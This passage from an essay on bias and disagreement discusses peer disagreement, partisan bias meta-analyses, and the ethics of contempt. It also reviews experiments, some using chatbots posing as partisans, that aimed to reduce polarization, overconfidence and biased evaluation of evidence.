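The review objects that a systematic error need not be a bias. People who once believed that the Sun circled the Earth were following misleading evidence. A basketball referee who always calls the same foul wrongly, against both teams alike, is incompetent but not biased. Kelly admits that his definition departs somewhat from ordinary usage. The difference between systematic error and bias matters when people judge a rival group. Ben's estimates might be low only because his newspaper never reported the laws that worked. He might then change his mind as soon as he saw the missing reports, and Ann would be wrong to give up on him.

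### What counts as evidence of bias

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean discounting what someone says by attributing a bias to them. Hilary Putnam did this to his fellow philosopher Robert Nozick after long, patient arguments about politics had failed to resolve their disagreement. Putnam decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from seeing the matter properly, and he kept his own views. Ballantyne asks what would entitle someone to discount an opponent in this way.

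Ballantyne rejects the argument that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since they are as clever and well informed as I am, only bias can explain their mistake. He calls this dogmatic dismissal and objects that it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, even someone who plainly knew more. General Bond made this mistake if he called Colonel Wards alarmist only because Wards contradicted what Bond already believed about the Japanese.

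The argument is stronger when the evidence is overwhelming. Some members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs taken from space and still think the Earth is flat, so something must be interfering with their judgment. Ballantyne accepts this, but thinks few of the disagreements people care about involve such strong evidence.

Pointing to a known source of bias is often more useful. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a high-school music contest and feel sure that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You now have a reason to discount his opinion that doesn't depend on your own opinion of Kirsten's playing. Ballantyne adds that you should consider whether anything offsets the bias. For example, the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoring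 his own students.

Finally, people may feel sure that they are unbiased and infer that the other side must be biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits to reasoning this way. He thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, though he concedes that saying so makes him sound "like a bit of a jerk".

Ballantyne thinks the bias blind spot undermines Fumerton's argument, and he explains why using an analogy he credits to Adam Elga. A pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet may develop hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs her reasoning while it still feels normal. If she knows this, she should doubt her fuel calculations. Repeating them won't settle the matter, because hypoxia would impair the second attempt too, so she needs something like an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators studied low air pressure in a steel chamber. The notes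 made inside include the complaint "some bastard has turned tap", from the moment when onlookers let the air back in because they saw that two of the men had turned blue and could hardly stand.

Someone who knows about the blind spot is in the pilot's position and can't show they are unbiased by searching their own thoughts. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly goes further and argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable test for bias.

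Ballantyne thinks psychological research also weakens many arguments that someone is biased because a known source of bias is present. People look for things that might bias an opponent, but seldom for things that might improve the opponent's judgment. They also tend to explain other people's behavior by character when the situation explains it better, a mistake called the fundamental attribution error. For example, they may think a cyclist who crashes is reckless when he was late for an appointment. And they may share the bias they identify. If you were Kirsten's mother, your opinion of the contest would deserve no more weight than that of Aksel's father.

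Ballantyne concludes that people can justifiably dismiss their opponents as biased less often than they would like, and should hold many controversial beliefs with less confidence. Mandel and colleagues weaken his case a little, because they think the survey questions produce much of the bias blind spot. His argument also doesn't show that any particular opponent is reliable. If you can't tell whether someone is biased, you still have to judge their reliability by whatever else you know.

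### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally competent to answer it. Christensen holds that disagreement with a peer should lower your confidence substantially, unless you have a reason to discount the peer's opinion that doesn't depend on the reasoning behind your own view. Elga similarly thinks you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own.

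Suppose you and another person each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, make your mistakes independently, and have no reason beforehand to favor either answer. When you disagree, exactly one of you is right, and you are both equally likely to be that person. Your confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 50%. If you had independent evidence that the other person was right only 60% of the time, you could be 73% sure of your answer. If they were just guessing, you could stay at 80%.

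Disagreement from a group should lower your confidence more when its members reached their answers independently. If you and three peers are each right 80% of the time, and all three independently give the opposite answer to yours, your confidence should fall to about 6%. But if all three repeated the same broadcaster, who is also right 80% of the time, they count as one source, and your confidence should be 50%.

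These calculations use only people's records, not the evidence on the question itself. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, argues that the original evidence still counts. He agrees that disagreement should usually lower your confidence somewhat, because it suggests you may have made a mistake. But he thinks that whoever judged the evidence correctly is entitled to more confidence than the person who misjudged it. This advantage can shrink to almost nothing as the number of independent peers grows.

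Kelly takes a similar view of bias. According to *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024), he thinks that people who are in fact unbiased can rely on that fact to conclude that their opponent is biased, and that some question-begging reasoning is permissible.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an imaginary man called Truenorth, who was born with an internal compass but has no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun around at a party, he points north ten times out of ten, though nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks that although Truenorth is perfectly reliable, he is no more rational in trusting himself than someone who makes a lucky guess.

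Even if Kelly is right about what unbiased people may conclude, biased people will also think they are unbiased. He speculates that "the rich get richer", because people with accurate views on a topic also judge other people and sources well, and so learn more, while people with biased views choose bad sources and their views get worse. Ann and Ben, who came to trust different institutes, could each believe they were the one getting richer. Christensen's demand for an independent reason is more useful to them, because both could check whether it was met.

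### Are the two political sides equally biased?

Liberals or conservatives might have reason to dismiss the other side as biased if research showed that it was more biased than their own. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 951 American visitors to a website. Democrats called the average Republican much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans said the reverse. The paper then combined the results of 51 experimental studies, with 18,815 American participants, to find out whether either side was right. In each study, people judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics.

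| | Partisan bias (r) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |
| Difference between the sides, averaged across studies | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 |

The correlation r would be 0 if there were no bias. A value of 0.245 means that people rated information about half a standard deviation higher when it supported their views than when it challenged them. Liberals and conservatives were biased to almost the same degree.

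Results varied widely between studies. In a study on health care, bias was 0.449 among conservatives and 0.106 among liberals. In a study on gun control, it was 0.270 among liberals and −0.248 among conservatives, meaning that conservatives leaned against their own side. The averages therefore depend partly on which topics researchers chose to study.

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, argue that these choices undermine the conclusion, because the researchers picked issues and methods for other purposes and in ways that avoided differences between the two sides. They also argue that the bias in these studies is not irrational, and that it makes no sense to discuss bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. They think it is closer to the truth to say that good habits of reasoning are more common among American liberals.

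In reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) points out that few of the studies set out to compare the two sides, so the researchers had little reason to favor either result. Mostly liberal researchers might equally have drifted toward topics that made liberals look good. The reply calls suspicion in either direction "mere conjecture".

On rationality, Ditto and colleagues say they included only studies in which people judged the information itself, not those that measured only people's general attitudes afterward. This is not a complete defense, because Ann and Ben showed that unbiased people can reasonably judge an unfamiliar source by whether it agrees with them. Ditto and colleagues are more convincing when they describe people who watched a video of a protest and found the same behavior more intimidating if they opposed the cause. They also cite a study in which people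 judged identical ballot marks, but the bias there was only 0.041, which could easily be due to chance.

The two sides could be equally biased and still differ in accuracy. If one side's news media were more accurate, its members would hold more true beliefs, even if they were just as quick as the other side to accept claims that suited them. Ditto concludes that comparing the accuracy of the two sides reveals little about their psychology. But a person deciding whom to believe needs to know who is accurate, so equal bias is not a reason to trust both sides equally.

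### Can contempt be justified?

Someone can distrust a group's claims without despising its members. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object accurately, as when someone fears a charging bull that really is dangerous. Michelle Mason and Macalester Bell both argue that contempt is sometimes a justified response to serious faults of character. Bell thinks it especially suits faults such as arrogance and racism, in which people claim a superiority they don't have. Critics influenced by Immanuel Kant reply that we owe every person some respect, whatever they have done. Others object that contempt condemns a whole person for some of their faults.

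Contempt for a large group is harder to defend than contempt for one person, because it is warranted only if nearly all the members have the fault. People are also poor judges of how many members have it. Puryear, Kubin and Gray found that people greatly overestimate how many of their opponents approve of acts such as embezzlement.

Contempt might damage judgment even when it is fitting. Ballantyne describes a clever talk-show host whose disdain for her opponents biases her, which gives listeners a reason to reject what she says about them. By the same argument, people who feel contempt for a group should be wary of their own opinions about it. But this assumes that contempt biases people, and experiments have not yet isolated its effect.

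Contempt could also lead people to ignore useful information from a source that really is biased. Suppose Aksel's father would prefer Aksel's performance 95% of the time when Aksel had played better, and 70% of the time when Kirsten had. If you missed the contest and started at even odds, his praise for Aksel should make you only 58% sure that Aksel played better. But if he said that Kirsten played better, you should be 86% sure that she did, because he would rarely say so if it were false. A listener who ignored him out of contempt would miss this more informative opinion.

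### Which track record supports the distrust?

Readers can judge whether their distrust of a group is reasonable by checking the group's past claims against a source that both sides accept, such as an official count, and not against the disputed view itself. Those claims should concern a subject similar to the one now in dispute, because a party that misjudged unemployment may still be right about crime.

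It helps to choose the questions before looking up the answers, since a partisan who chooses afterward can pick the ones the other side got wrong. It also helps to score one's own side on the same questions. An excerpt from Kelly's book in Princeton Alumni Weekly shows why friends are poor judges of each other's records. Thomas Jefferson wrote that no motive of friendship or hatred could bias George Washington's decisions, but Kelly notes that Jefferson could not see some of Washington's biases because he shared them.

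A short record proves little. A source that is right 80% of the time will get at least four out of ten questions wrong about 12% of the time by chance, but it will get at least 20 out of 50 wrong only about 0.1% of the time. A reader who has found four errors in ten claims therefore has reason to trust the group somewhat less and keep checking, but should still listen when it presents new evidence.

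## What makes people more accurate or less certain?

Checking a rival group's record takes effort, and people who despise the group may see no point in it. Researchers have tried to make people less hostile, more even-handed with evidence, and less sure of themselves, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, someone can come to like their opponents and still be wrong about the unemployment rate, or lose confidence in a belief that was true.

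### Warmer, but not for long

Four recent projects tried to reduce hostility. In *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Alam and Gill (2024) had American partisans read about Sabrina, a 19-year-old member of the other party whose upbringing had shaped her politics. The text added that everyone's views come from such experiences and that new experiences can change them. In *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers*, Tausch, Birtel and colleagues (2024) arranged video calls for 60 pairs of British voters, each with one supporter and one opponent of leaving the European Union. After some friendly personal questions, 31 pairs explained their views on Brexit to each other. The other 29 discussed Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's departure from the royal family, and didn't know they were on opposite sides of Brexit.

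The other two projects used AI chatbots. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. (This is a different Kim from the one who ran the writing tasks about disliked parties.) In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot pose as a typical member of the other party, while a comparison group debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. The table shows how much warmer people felt toward the other side than the comparison group did, in degrees on a feeling thermometer.

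| Intervention | Right afterward | Later | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life story of an opponent | 3 (Democrats), 5 (Republicans) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Conversation about Brexit | 9.6 | No detectable effect after a month | Not measured |
| Opponent chatbot that agreed | 4.3 | No detectable effect after a month | Not measured |
| Typical opponent chatbot, five minutes (Democrats only) | 9.8 | 1.0 after a week, not significant | Measured in a separate study |

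The life story had an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The typical opponent chatbot had an effect of 0.46 standard deviations at first and 0.05 a week later. Lira Luttges and colleagues combined two follow-ups and found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.12 after a week. In the Brexit study, warmth rose by 0.63 standard deviations among people who discussed Brexit and barely changed among the rest.

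Kim and colleagues compared their chatbots with one that belonged to the participant's own party and agreed with the participant. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed also reduced affective polarization, by 3 degrees, but mainly because people felt colder toward their own party. Reporting only the gap between people's ratings of the two parties would make this look like progress, although hardly anyone had come to like their opponents more.

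### Did contempt fall?

Two of these projects measured contempt separately, which is rare. In one of Alam and Gill's experiments, Republicans who read the life story rated their contempt for Democrats at 2.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.28 for those who didn't. Among Democrats, contempt hardly differed (2.49 and 2.57), but compassion rose from 1.69 to 1.94. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. With two-tailed tests, the drop in Republicans' contempt would not have been significant after correcting for the seven emotions tested.

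In the Brexit study, contempt fell by 0.34 points more on a seven-point scale among people who discussed Brexit than among those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.72 to a rise of 0.04, so the study was too small to show whether the conversation reduced contempt. There was no sign of a reduction a month later. The conversation did lead people to attribute the other side's views less to emotion and outside influences such as the media, which is close to seeing opponents as less biased. This effect had also disappeared after a month.

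Contempt also affects who takes part. Of the 586 people who completed Tausch and colleagues' first survey, 102 declined to go further, and they felt more contempt for the other side than those who agreed to continue. Chatbots may help. Lira Luttges and colleagues had partisans choose between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for some length of time. On average, people found talking to a human opponent as unpleasant as thinking about death for 9.7 minutes, compared with 5.1 minutes for a chatbot. In another experiment, 67% of people who had just talked to an opponent chatbot chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61% of those who had debated about cats and dogs.

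Alam and Gill (2026) chose a life story because they think of partisan hostility as blame, which *Partisan Animosity as Blame* defines as a hostile attitude toward people who seem to think or act immorally. Partisans seldom see their opponents act, so they mostly blame them for their beliefs and intentions. A man who interrupts a woman may annoy us less once we learn that he is deaf in one ear and hadn't heard her speaking. Learning how someone's upbringing formed their politics should have a similar effect. Among Democrats, the change in feeling went with a weaker belief that people control how their character forms, but among Republicans it did not.

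This account fits anger better than contempt. People who blame someone often want to reform them, while contemptuous people tend to think reform is hopeless, so the statement that people can change might weaken contempt. But a life story that explains where Sabrina's views came from gives readers no reason to think they are right, and could even lead readers to pity her for her upbringing. Alam and Gill didn't measure whether readers became more willing to consider her arguments.

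### Learning from an exaggerated opponent

Of the four projects, only the one by Lira Luttges and colleagues tested accuracy. They asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats guessed that the average Republican opposed such products, but Republicans were moderately in favor of them. Everyone then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot posing as an opponent and guessed again. Their second guesses were 0.39 points (0.46 standard deviations) closer to the truth.

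Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08 on the scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic chatbot scored 4.58, compared with 4.15 for real Democrats. But Democrats' original guesses about Republicans were even less accurate.

Suppose a Democrat guesses 2.5 for Republicans and then moves halfway toward the chatbot's answer, to 2.79. Their error shrinks from 1.23 points to 0.94. But a Democrat who first guessed 3.7 would move to 3.39, and their error would grow from 0.03 to 0.34. A chatbot that gives an exaggerated answer can therefore make people more accurate if their own guess was even more exaggerated, but less accurate if they were already close to the truth.

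Democrats improved more than Republicans, whose guesses about Democrats had been fairly accurate on average. Republicans still improved, perhaps because their individual guesses were further off than the average suggests. This study had no comparison group, so some people may have guessed better the second time just because they had thought about the question more. People whose guesses improved more also warmed more toward the other party. That is only a correlation, and experiments that corrected beliefs about opponents have had mixed effects on hostility.

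Kim and colleagues' results show why researchers should measure accuracy directly. After talking to a chatbot that played a political opponent who agreed with them, people thought the two parties were about 10 points closer on that issue on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had told the chatbot to agree with whatever the participant thought, and they didn't compare people's answers with the parties' real positions. If the parties were far apart, the conversation could have made people less accurate.

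### Asking what you would think of the opposite result

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the earlier experiment with supporters and opponents of the death penalty. They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

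*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes a follow-up experiment in which participants who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original. Participants who considered the opposite did not rate the study that agreed with them more highly, and their views did not become more extreme. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias, even without an explicit instruction to consider it.

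The earlier example of a reader who checked unwelcome studies more often than welcome ones shows why this might work. Telling the reader to be fair would change little, because they already feel fair. But if they ask whether they would have stopped after one check if a welcome study had found the opposite, they may notice the difference and check it again.

Stafford takes the result as good news about human nature, because people seem to want the truth and lack only a method for finding it. The experiment doesn't quite show that, since a person could want their side to be right and still find it hard to excuse a flaw after imagining the same flaw in an opponent's study.

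The method also has a drawback when people have good reason to expect one result. Ann, who thought it 80% likely that a gun law had worked, was right to trust an unknown institute more when its report agreed with her. If she rated both possible reports equally, she would ignore what she already knew. The method is better for judging how well someone conducted a study than for judging whether its conclusion is true.

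### Training people to notice bias

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people trust their own introspection too much, so teaching them its limits might shrink the bias blind spot. In 2007, Pronin and Kugler taught participants how much of their judgment happens outside awareness. Afterward, participants no longer claimed to be less biased than others. But admitting to bias doesn't necessarily make a person less biased.

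Training that includes practice has had wider effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including the bias blind spot and confirmation bias. The game, which gave players feedback on their mistakes, reduced the biases by about a third or more at first and by about a quarter or more at least two months later. The video had smaller effects that also lasted.

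These tests covered the same biases as the training, so people might have done well on them without reasoning differently elsewhere. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore gave business students a case to solve without telling them it was connected to the training. Students who had already done the training were less likely to choose a poor solution that fitted their first hypothesis. The course timetable, not random assignment, determined who trained before the case. The case also didn't involve a rival group, so it doesn't show whether students would use the training when reading an opponent's argument.

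### Confronting people with their own scores

*Misperceptions are much harder to correct in people who know less than they think* (Anson, 2022) describes two experiments that began with a five-question politics quiz. In the first, some of the 1,021 participants read that 80 to 95% of other people had rejected five false political claims. People who had judged their own quiz scores accurately became more skeptical of the claims, in most cases by more than 5 percentage points, but overconfident people did not. Anson also tested whether people accept corrections more readily once they learn how little they know.

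The second experiment had 1,209 participants, about 70% of them overconfident. One group received corrections, one received none, and one received corrections after a "reality check" that showed each person their quiz score and rank among 1,000 others. Anson (2022), in *Americans’ Knowledge Deficit, and Confidence Surplus, about Politics*, gives the example of someone who thought they had a perfect score and learned they had got one question right and done worse than 82% of their peers. Overconfident people's skepticism of the false claims rose by about 0.1% with corrections alone and by 4.4% when the reality check came first.

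Overconfident people may have had a sensible reason to ignore the corrections in the first experiment. If they thought they knew more about politics than most people, what most people believe was weak evidence that they were wrong. Learning how their knowledge ranked against other people's takes that reason away.

No group received the reality check without corrections, so the study can't rule out that the reality check by itself made people more skeptical. All five test claims were false, such as the claim that the United States spends 18% of its federal budget on foreign aid, when the real figure is below 1%. Someone who felt humbled and began to doubt everything, including true claims, would look more accurate on such a test. In signal detection terms, the reality check may have raised people's threshold for believing a claim without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability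 to tell true claims from false ones.

Hall and Smith found no benefit from a similar experience. About a third of their students took the politics test before rating their own knowledge, and the rest took it afterward. Those who took the test first were no less confident, but the students chose the order themselves. Most also already rated their knowledge modestly, so there was little overconfidence for the test to reduce. Anson also told people how they ranked, which may matter more than finding a test hard.

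Civics teaching can raise confidence as well as knowledge. *Calibrating confidence* followed 1,317 students through a course on American government. Their average score on five questions rose from 3.7 to 3.9, while their confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.3 on a scale of the same length. The gap between score and confidence shrank mainly because the average student had started out underconfident. Almost half of the students who started out overconfident with low scores became less so.

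Some of this may be regression to the mean, since the lowest scorers improved by about 1.5 questions while those with perfect scores scored 0.6 lower the second time. The study also had no comparison group of students who didn't take the course. Whether students count as underconfident depends on equating "extremely confident" with a perfect score. Still, if many people know more than they think, making everyone less certain would make some of them worse at judging their own knowledge.

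### Combinations that nobody has tried

None of these studies made people less contemptuous and then tested whether they could tell true claims from false ones. An experiment could have partisans talk with a well-informed opponent, then judge new claims from both parties and say how sure they are of each answer. If half the claims were true, researchers could see whether people had become more accurate or just more willing to agree.

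The same experiment could also test consider-the-opposite. People who despise a group may not bother to use the method on its arguments, and people who feel warmly toward it may still judge its studies more harshly than their own side's. If half of the participants in each experimental group learned the method, researchers could see whether it works better once contempt has fallen. They could also adapt the method's question to contempt by asking people whether they would have accepted the same argument from someone on their own side.

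Anson gave people their scores on basic political facts, not on the claims that divide the parties. Feedback might work differently on partisan questions. Learning that you were wrong about something your party cares about could make you humbler, or it could make you look for reasons to reject the correct answer.

Timing may also matter, because the warmth from a single conversation mostly fades within a week, while the effects of bias training have lasted at least two months. A friendly conversation might make people more willing to practice on their opponents' arguments, and the effects of that practice might last after the warmth fades. Testing this would require a follow-up of several months that measured contempt, accuracy and confidence separately.
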